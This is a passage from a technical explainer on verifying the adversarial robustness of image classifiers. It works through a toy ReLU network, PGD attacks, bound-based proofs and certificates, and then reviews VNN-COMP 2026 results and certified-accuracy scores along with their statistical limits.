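Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, propose to derive the limit from what people can recognise. An engineer first selects a type of change that people tolerate, such as noise, and defines it mathematically. A search then finds how strong the change can become before it affects human perception, and the network must be robust up to that strength. The researchers say that invisible changes should never alter the output, but that visible changes that leave the object recognisable need a separate argument.

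Asking people about every image would take too long, so they use an image-quality metric that predicts whether a person would notice a distortion. By this metric, random noise in one street photograph was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. When they added noise with a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 failed their requirement because it mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original.

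The limit is doubtful because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 corresponds to a typical change of 66 grey levels, which most people would notice. The example shows how the method works, but also why engineers should check the metric against real people before relying on it. A limit on random noise also cannot serve directly as an attack radius, because an attacker can arrange changes of the same size to form part of another object.

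Bartoldson and colleagues use human judgement after the attack instead. They keep the radius of 8/255 but remove from the test set the 727 images that the attack made invalid. On the remaining 9,273 images, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, and the estimated human average rises from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent. The filtered test set is a more realistic target, but an attack on another network could make different images invalid, so people would have to judge a new set of images for each network.

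## Proving or refuting the property

A single misclassified input in the ball around a test sample refutes the property, but a proof must cover every point in that ball. An attack is a program that searches for a misclassified input, and a verifier also tries to prove that none exists. Attacks are fast, but an attack that finds nothing doesn't prove the property. Proofs tend to be hardest when the attack radius is just below the critical radius, which is the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Rounding errors are also most likely to produce a wrong verdict there.

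### A small network to work with

The following network has two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The output g is the margin, so the property holds if g is positive throughout the ball. The sample is (0.5, 0.3), where h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.2 and g = 0.3. All radii for this network are in the L∞ norm.

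### Searching for a counterexample

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Godfrey and colleagues used, works as follows under L∞:

1. Start at the sample or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the slope of the margin with respect to each input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the sample, move it back to the limit. Do the same for pixel values below 0 or above 1.
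5. Stop if the classifier returns a wrong class. Otherwise return to the second step, up to a set number of times.

On the small network, let ε = 0.16 and the step size be 0.06. Near the sample both units are positive, so g = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3. Lowering x₂ lowers the margin, and x₁ has no effect. The first two steps take x₂ from 0.3 to 0.24 and then 0.18. The third would take it to 0.12, which is outside the ball, so PGD moves it back to 0.14. The margin at (0.5, 0.14) is 0.64 − 0.36 − 0.3 = −0.02, which refutes the property. Anyone can check this by running the network once on that point, without trusting the attack.

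At ε = 0.12 the same search stops at x₂ = 0.18, where the margin is 0.06. There is no counterexample at this radius, but the failed search doesn't prove that, because PGD can miss counterexamples. For example, it can miss one for a classifier with one input x and margin 0.1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.55), when the sample is at x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The slope at the sample is zero, so PGD never moves if it starts there, although the margin at 0.57 is −0.1. Random starting points help in this case because a quarter of the ball lies above 0.55, where the slope leads PGD to a counterexample. With thousands of input values, the corresponding region can be too small for random starts to hit.

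In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for SuperSimple, an entrant that runs PGD and then tries a quick proof. On problems with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as the competition's winner, αβ-CROWN. But on SoundnessBench, whose designers placed counterexamples where they are hard to find with PGD, αβ-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none.

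### The query that a verifier receives

A verifier takes the negated property and determines whether any input satisfies it. For the small network at ε = 0.12, the query in the first version of VNN-LIB is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.38))
(assert (<= X_0 0.62))
(assert (>= X_1 0.18))
(assert (<= X_1 0.42))

(assert (<= Y_0 0))
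```

The format numbers variables from zero, so X_0 and X_1 are x₁ and x₂, and Y_0 is the margin g. A separate file contains the network, which relates the output to the inputs. The first four assertions describe the ball, and the last describes a violation, which includes a tie.

For an MNIST digit labelled 7, the query needs a lower and an upper bound for each of the 784 pixels, or 1,568 bounds in all. The violation is nine alternatives joined by "or", one for each of the other digits.

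The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it fails, in which case the verifier should supply a counterexample. A verifier can also answer "unknown" or run out of time. It is sound if it never proves a false claim and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict.

### Bounds and case splitting

The simplest proof method passes intervals through the network. At ε = 0.08, x₁ lies between 0.42 and 0.58 and x₂ between 0.22 and 0.38. Their sum is at least 0.64 and their difference at most 0.36, so g ≥ 0.64 − 0.36 − 0.3 = −0.02. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because no input in the ball has a margin of −0.02.

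For any radius up to 0.4, the same calculation gives

g ≥ (0.8 − 2ε) − (0.2 + 2ε) − 0.3 = 0.3 − 4ε

Interval bounds therefore prove robustness only below ε = 0.075. The true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε, so the critical radius is 0.15, twice that value. The interval bound is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The sum is lowest when x₁ is small and the difference is highest when x₁ is large, so these extremes cannot occur together.

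A verifier can avoid this by keeping the formulas instead of only their ranges. Up to ε = 0.1, the difference x₁ − x₂ can't fall below zero, so both units pass on their inputs unchanged. The margin is then 2x₂ − 0.3 throughout the ball, and its lowest value is exactly 0.3 − 2ε.

At ε = 0.12 the difference ranges from −0.04 to 0.44, so its sign is no longer fixed, and h₂ is an "unstable" unit. A verifier can split the ball into two cases:

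- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then g = 2x₂ − 0.3. Since x₂ is at least 0.18, g is at least 0.06.
- If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then h₂ = 0 and g = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3. Since the sum is at least 0.56, g is at least 0.26.

Every input in the ball belongs to one of these cases and both bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

A third method, linear relaxation, replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For inputs from −0.04 to 0.44, ReLU lies on or below the line joining (−0.04, 0) and (0.44, 0.44). Replacing h₂ with this line gives a lower bound of 0.04 for the margin, so the proof at radius 0.12 succeeds without a split. For radii from 0.1 to 0.4, the bound is 0.4 − 3ε, which is positive only when ε is below about 0.133.

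The table gives the lower bound on the margin from each method.

| Radius ε | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Case splitting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | robust |
| 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | robust |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 | robust |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | robust |
| 0.16 | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.02 | refuted by (0.5, 0.14) |

Most leading verifiers combine relaxation and splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its main loop. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If it is negative, the verifier picks an unstable unit, creates a subproblem for each sign of its input, and bounds each subproblem separately. It keeps splitting the subproblems whose bounds are still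 negative, and the property is proved once every subproblem has a positive bound.

A split usually tightens the bound because it removes the uncertainty about one unit. Ren and colleagues found that in runs of αβ-CROWN on five networks, the bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6 to 99.9 per cent of splits. They therefore fixed several units at once without computing the bounds in between, backtracking if they had fixed more than necessary. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this cut the average verification time by 17 to 30 per cent compared with existing tools.

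### Why larger radii usually take more work

In the small network, the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum is 2ε, so it grows with the radius. The number of unstable units also grows, from none at radii up to 0.1 to one at radii up to 0.4 and two beyond that. With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or about a million for 20 units. A verifier rarely needs to examine them all, because one positive bound can settle many combinations at once, though looser bounds settle fewer.

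This trend applies only to proofs, because a counterexample exists above the critical radius. The hardest queries therefore tend to lie just below that radius, where the property is true but the lowest margin is close to zero.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the verifier αβ-CROWN went from quick proofs to timeouts as the attack radius approached the distance to the decision boundary. The team used networks whose units raise their inputs to a power instead of applying ReLU, and placed each of five samples 0.02 from a known point on the boundary. αβ-CROWN had 300 seconds per sample. At radius 0.015 it proved all five robust, in about 8 seconds each. At 0.019 it proved four, and at 0.0199 only one. It ran out of time on the rest and returned no counterexamples. The samples are few,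 and the team used a numerical search rather than a proof to check that no other part of the boundary entered the ball around each sample.

A network tested at a larger radius can be easier to verify than a different network tested at a smaller one. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers that their developers trained to be easy to verify. αβ-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the two networks trained and tested at radius 2/255 had 658 and 1,433 timeouts, while the two at 8/255 had only 134 and 132. Training for the larger radius probably produced networks with tighter bounds; the larger radius did not itself make proofs easier. The training probably also made the networks much less accurate. The first network at 2/255 classified 83.5 per cent of unaltered images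 correctly, and its counterpart at 8/255 only 57.2 per cent.

### What NP-hardness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly whenever one exists. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. If they are right, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some networks, so improvements in software or hardware cannot remove all the hard cases.

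The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, shows why verification is hard. It consists of small networks translated from logical formulas. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and another is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The verifier must determine whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. The answer also determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

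However, the theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular network can be easy to verify. Four verifiers correctly answered all 100 SAT ReLU queries, which had up to 100 variables. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that may answer "unknown", such as interval bounds, which take only about as long to compute as running the network twice.

Brau and colleagues conclude from NP-completeness that complete verification cannot be used in real time on networks of interesting size. That may be good practical advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. αβ-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, within a total limit of six hours. Some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel, though, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard they were to prove.

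### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

The simplest way to get a certificate, or guaranteed radius, is to divide the margin by a bound on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is 0.3 and can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, it stays positive at every distance below 0.3/L.

In the small network, changing both inputs by up to ε changes g by at most 2ε, whichever units are active. With L = 2 the certificate is 0.3/2 = 0.15, which equals the critical radius. But finding the best value of L is hard for a large network, so a common shortcut is to multiply the bounds for the individual layers. Here the input to each hidden unit can change by 2ε, and the output layer can add the changes in both units, which gives 4ε. The certificate is then 0.3/4 = 0.075, the same limit that intervals gave.

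Brau and colleagues state the general rule for a network with several classes. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, with distances between inputs and between score lists both measured in the Lp norm. The certificate is

C(x) = (highest score − second-highest score) / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The extra factor is needed because the highest score can fall while another class's score rises, as with standard robustness. The factor is 2 under L∞ and √2 under L2. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.3 under L∞ and about 0.42 under L2.

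In a deep network, the layers' overestimates multiply. If each of ten layers overstates the change by a factor of two, the certificate is about a thousand times too small. Engineers therefore build some networks so that no layer can enlarge a change in its input, which guarantees L = 1 for the whole network. A linear layer has this property under L2 if the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most it can stretch any input, is at most 1. Training must then produce large margins, because a guarantee is of little use when the margin is tiny.

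Once L is known, certifying a sample takes one run of the network, with no search or case splitting. The guarantee holds apart from rounding errors, but a sample without a large enough certificate may still be robust.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a new classifier built from an existing one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input can't shift the vote shares much, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution.

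The certified radius depends on the winning class's share of the vote. Suppose the original classifier has a flat decision boundary at Euclidean distance r from the input, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A winning share of 97.7 per cent therefore corresponds to a distance of 2σ. A flat boundary is the worst case, so if the winning class has probability p above one half, the winning class can't change within an L2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) for any original classifier.

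A program can't compute p exactly for a large network, so it must estimate p from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 10,000 copies do, the radius rises to only 3.20σ. For σ = 0.25, these radii are 0.62 and 0.80. Around a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 ball of radius 0.80 contains the L∞ ball only up to a radius of about 3.7 grey levels.

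Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, without access to its internal structure. But Brau and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation, because each answer requires many runs of the network. Its guarantee also covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original, and is probabilistic, so it has some chance of being wrong. When a sound verifier proves the property for the original network, there is no such chance of error.

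### Finding the critical radius by bisection

A bisection search for the small network's critical radius starts with the range from 0 to 0.25. The verifier proves the property at 0.125, finds counterexamples at 0.1875 and then 0.15625, and proves the property at 0.140625. These four queries place the critical radius between 0.140625 and 0.15625, and four more would reduce the width of the range to about 0.001.

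These queries repeat much of the same work. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this repetition by reusing conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of unit signs that the verifier has proved incompatible with a violation. For example, at ε = 0.1875, the case x₁ < x₂ gives a margin of at least 0.125, so it contains no violation. A smaller ball contains no new inputs, so the verifier can skip this case at 0.15625 and 0.140625. Conflicts found at a smaller radius can't be reused at a larger one, because the extra inputs may include a violation.

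Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for the critical radii of 1,000 MNIST test images to a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 seconds to 233.5. Marabou solved 185 images within the time limit, up from 160, and left 815 unsolved.

Reusing conflicts helps more when the verifier splits the ball itself into smaller regions. Every new region lies inside the one before it, so all earlier conflicts still apply. On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, the average time fell from 84.1 seconds to 43.9.

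### Where verifiers stood in 2026

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems with standard hardware and time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. Many concern local robustness, and others involve controllers, power systems and databases.

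αβ-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 per cent. The table shows its results and those of six other entrants. Penalised results include both wrong answers and claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised results |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
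| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as αβ-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs. It had no results on several benchmarks, which accounts for part of both gaps. The difference is still consistent with the small example, where PGD refuted the property at 0.16 in three steps but proving it at 0.14 required case splitting. Two developers built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

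The people who propose a competition benchmark choose its networks, radii and time limits, and often remove problems that are too easy. A verifier with a high success rate in the competition therefore won't necessarily settle 94 per cent of robustness queries elsewhere. For CIFAR-100, they left out images whose robustness a basic bound method could already prove, and αβ-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 remaining problems.

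### Proofs that nobody can check

The right answer to most competition problems is unknown. If verifiers return different results, one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and the organisers then penalise those that reported a proof. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If no verifier produces a counterexample, every reported proof counts as correct.

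This rule can reward invalid proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the lowest and highest outputs, and reports "unsat" if none violates the property. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound because the search may have missed a more extreme output. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs.

On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while αβ-CROWN proved 123. No verifier found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its method may work better on these networks, but some of its 77 additional proofs could also be wrong. The competition can't rule this out because the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which PGD found adversarial examples. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

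Problems with known answers are a better test of verifiers. Troxell and colleagues built 225 problems on which the property holds, most of them with a mathematical argument that it does, and ran five verifiers on them. One construction uses pairs of hidden units in which at least one unit is always positive, although either can be zero. A verifier that treats the units separately misses this connection, as intervals did with h₁ and h₂. PyRAT proved the property on all 14 problems of this kind, αβ-CROWN on 13, NeuralSAT on 6 and Marabou on 2.

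For another 31 problems, the team computed the critical radius with mixed-integer programming, which represents the two states of each ReLU with a 0-or-1 variable. They then set the radius slightly below the critical value. No verifier gave the correct answer on more than 27 of these problems. Some ran out of time, and several wrongly reported a violation, for example at 0.999 times the critical radius. Optimisation programs also work with rounded numbers, so the reference answers are less certain when the radius is this close to the threshold.

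In a separate test with radii above the critical radius, where a counterexample must exist, a popular verifier reported proofs of robustness. It had a bug in handling alternatives joined by "or", which robustness queries use to list the rival classes. Omitting a single rival from the check is enough to produce a false proof. The developers have since fixed the bug. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, because anyone can test a claimed counterexample by running the network, while refuting a false proof requires finding a counterexample.

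### Rounding errors

Even a bug-free verifier can give a wrong verdict if it ignores rounding. Mathematical proofs about networks usually assume exact real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. At the point (0.5, 0.15), the margin of the small network is exactly zero, so the strict property fails at ε = 0.15. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a computer gets about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ if it adds h₂ and 0.3 before subtracting the sum from h₁. Both results are positive, so either would count as a pass.

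Rounding errors are tiny, but they can add up over the millions of operations in a large network, and many verifiers make them larger by using lower precision on graphics processors to save time. A bound computed as barely positive may then actually be negative. A verifier can prevent such false proofs by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

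Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because one verifier could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one. In 2026 the input had to lie strictly within the permitted region, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed program. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 10⁻⁴, the submission still earned full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise a verifier that claimed a proof.

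Two verifiers can give contradictory answers and both earn points. At ε = 0.14999 the small network is robust, with a lowest margin of 0.00002. A verifier that proves this earns 10 points, but so does one that returns the input (0.5, 0.15001) as a counterexample, because the margin there is close enough to zero to fall within the tolerance.

Fixing the reference program makes the competition's verdicts repeatable, but a deployed network may run on different hardware or add numbers in a different order. The proof then applies to a slightly different function from the one in use. Leaving a margin between the required radius and the critical radius reduces this risk, provided the verifier's bounds allow for the deployed program's rounding errors. To guard against errors in the verifier itself, the organisers eventually want to require that every "unsat" answer come with a proof that a separate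 program can check.

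## From one sample to a test set

A proof for one sample covers only the ball around that sample. To assess a whole classifier, researchers check the property on many test samples and report the share that satisfy it at a stated radius. Verifiers usually leave some samples undecided, so published scores are lower or upper bounds on that share. The scores estimate how often the property holds for inputs like those in the test set, but they don't guarantee that it holds for a new input, which may lie outside every ball checked.

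### Robust accuracy and its bounds

For a test set of n labelled samples, robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that satisfy the label form:

RA(ε) = (number of samples with f(x) = y throughout the ball of radius ε) / n

At ε = 0, RA(ε) is ordinary accuracy. Larger balls contain the smaller ones around the same sample, so a sample that drops out of the count as ε grows never returns, and RA(ε) cannot rise. It steps down at each sample's critical radius.

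The curve describes a single classifier. Researchers often train a separate network for each radius, so published scores at two radii usually belong to different curves.

An exact value requires a verdict for every sample, so most papers report a bound instead. Certified accuracy is the share of samples that the classifier gets right and for which a sound method has proved the property. Accuracy under attack is the share that it gets right and for which an attack has found no adversarial example. Every proved sample is robust, and every robust sample survives any attack, so

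certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a team tests 100 samples at radius 0.1. The classifier gets 8 wrong before any change. An attack finds adversarial examples for 25 of the other 92, and a verifier proves the property for 55. The last 12 are undecided, because the attack found nothing and the verifier ran out of time. Certified accuracy is 55 per cent and accuracy under attack is 67 per cent, so robust accuracy lies between them. If a longer run then proves the property for 7 of the undecided samples and refutes it for 5, both bounds become 62 per cent.

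The same team might get these counts at other radii:

| Radius | Wrong at the centre | Refuted | Undecided | Proved | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 80 | 80 to 83% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 25 | 12 | 55 | 55 to 67% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 61 | 20 | 11 | 11 to 31% |

If the team carries proofs over to smaller radii and adversarial examples over to larger ones, neither bound can rise with the radius. Without this step, a badly tuned attack can make accuracy appear to rise because it misses adversarial examples that it found at a smaller radius.

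If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, computing one certified radius per sample gives the whole certified accuracy curve, because each sample is certified at every radius up to that value. Under L2, Brau and colleagues define certified accuracy at ε as the share of samples whose margin for the true class exceeds √2 · L · ε.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the certifier is sound. Brau and colleagues report that a team found exploitable errors in the original certifier for GloRo, a type of network with a known Lipschitz constant. In one demonstration, the faulty certifier certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. A certified accuracy higher than the accuracy under attack always indicates an error.

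A common way to compute the constant can also cause such errors. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and certified radii that are too large. If a program understates the constant of each of 20 layers by 1 per cent, it inflates every radius by about 22 per cent.

### Current scores

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares four ways of training networks so that a verifier can prove them robust. All four use interval bounds during training (IBP stands for "interval bound propagation") and penalise the network when the bounds allow a wrong class. The table gives the highest certified accuracy the paper lists for its own networks, and that network's ordinary accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images.

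| Images | L∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite in October 2026 is still about 74 per cent, achieved by the network from Bartoldson's team. This is more than twice the certified score at the same radius of 8/255.

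Attacks that miss adversarial examples explain little of the difference. Kaulen and colleagues also attacked four networks trained for certification at 8/255, and accuracy under attack was between 35.68 and 38.77 per cent, so even perfect proofs could not have raised their certified accuracy above 39 per cent. These networks are less robust than Bartoldson's network appears to be, partly because they misclassify about half of the unaltered images. The training data also differed. Bartoldson's team used 300 million generated images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

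The 74 per cent is only an upper bound, since nobody has proved the property for those images. Raising it would also take far more computation. Brau and colleagues report that training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and that, by the team's own extrapolation, reaching the predicted limit of about 90 per cent would take around 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

At 2/255, the lower and upper bounds ranked the four training methods differently. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings, certified them with a fast incomplete method, and attacked them:

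| Training method | Certified by the fast method | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The two older methods at the top of the table score higher on certified accuracy, but the two newer ones score higher on accuracy under attack. The newer methods do better under complete verification, with published certified accuracies of 62.84 per cent for SABR and 63.24 per cent for MTL-IBP. The fast verification method had failed to prove robustness in many cases where it held, so its scores partly measured how easy each network was to verify.

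On full-sized ImageNet, recent progress in certification has come from networks with a known Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. It reports certified accuracy up to 8 percentage points above earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 radius of 1. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a certificate at that radius covers all L∞ perturbations only up to about two-thirds of a grey level, so the result is not comparable with scores at the usual L∞ radius of four grey levels (4/255). Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so its guarantee depends on rounding during training as well as in the final certificate.

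### A medical example

*Quantum-inspired orthogonal adapters for certifiably robust medical image classification* (2026) gives certified scores at two radii for one practical task. According to Business News This Week, the company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste adapted BRONet, a certified ImageNet network, to diagnose hair loss from images of 143 patients. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a network's weights and therefore its Lipschitz constant, which weakens the certificates. The team instead added layers that preserve distances whatever their settings, so the constant stayed the same.

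| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-preserving layers | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA (a small set of added weights) | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

Full fine-tuning gave the highest ordinary accuracy but much lower certified accuracy. A looser Lipschitz constant shrinks the certificates even where a network is robust, so the networks with zero certified accuracy at 108/255 may still be robust on some images at that radius. The attacks the team tried on the new method never succeeded within a certified radius, as expected if the certificates are sound.

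The radii are probably Euclidean, since layers of this kind preserve L2 distance. If so, changing one colour value by 36 of 255 levels reaches the smaller radius. A change of the same Euclidean size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than a tenth of a level. The network therefore keeps its diagnosis on 63.8 per cent of the images only under very slight changes.

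### Tuning and the choice of network

Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified robustness. Papers have commonly reported results for a single setting. Kaulen and colleagues argue that this makes comparisons unreliable, since one method may look better only because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it for longer.

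They ran 300 training trials for each method on each benchmark and kept the networks that no other trial beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, introduced in 2020, benefited most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In an earlier systematic comparison, it reached 67.60 per cent ordinary and 57.11 per cent certified accuracy, and the new search found a network with 76.33 and 60.94 per cent. At 8/255, the best certified accuracies they list for the four methods ranged from 34.41 to 35.35 per cent, with plain IBP the highest. They conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since this type of training began.

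Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, so that others could compare the results, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. The results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Published scores, including those in the table above, are therefore probably higher than the same methods would achieve on new images.

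Their results also suggest that much of the time spent on proofs makes little difference when comparing networks. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 did not change which networks were best. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and ten more to tell whether pictures of the surface of Mars showed frost. For each network, they ran αβ-CROWN on 100 test images for up to five minutes per image and property. They used the stability form, so the certified share can include images the network misclassifies.

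| Images | L∞ radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. The spread was this small partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as it reached 99.4 per cent on the test set.

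The certified shares vary widely partly because the curve falls steeply at these radii. On MNIST, the mean drops by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in the radius, so a network whose critical radii are all 0.001 larger than average would score about 30 points higher at 0.007. The seeds may have shifted the critical radii by only around a seventh, but even a shift that small makes a large difference to the score at one fixed radius. A plot of the whole curve would show the shift directly.

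Eleven papers on certified robustness claimed gains of 2.04 to 9.85 points without giving confidence intervals. Le and Cao compare these gains with their own standard deviations and conclude that the gains are probably unconvincing. Their evidence does not support this conclusion for certified training, because they used ordinary training for their own networks. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but they would probably have revealed a spread of 20 or 30 points. The recommendation to report variation between seeds is still sound, since a gain of half a point could easily be due to chance.

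They also checked whether a network with a lucky seed stays ahead on other images, by comparing its results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST and ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 on the Mars images. The weaker correlations may be due more to the sample size than to the networks. With 50 images, a share near one half has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points, as large as most of the differences between the Mars networks.

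### What a score supports statistically

A test-set score estimates the share of future inputs that would satisfy the property. If the n samples are independent and the true share is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a certified accuracy of 64.54 per cent on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 63.6 to 65.5 per cent. In the example with 100 samples, the sampling error is about ten times as large and adds to the uncertainty from the undecided cases. At the same 95 per cent level, the bounds of 55 and 67 per cent widen to about 45 and 76 per cent for future inputs.

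These intervals depend on the test samples being drawn in the same way as future inputs, independently of each other and without influencing the network. Tuning on the test set breaks the last condition. The hair-loss study may not fully meet the independence condition, because several images of one patient are likely to resemble each other. The team names validation by patient as a next step. Wrong labels also affect the estimate, mostly on ImageNet.

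Even if all 10,000 test images satisfied the property, up to 0.03 per cent of future images could still violate it, at 95 per cent confidence. That would be up to 300 violations in every million images.

The estimate also assumes that the original image is chosen at random. An attacker who can choose the image will look for one with a small critical radius. A model with a robust accuracy of 62 per cent gives little protection against that attacker, because 38 of every 100 images are suitable targets.

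### How much the tested balls cover

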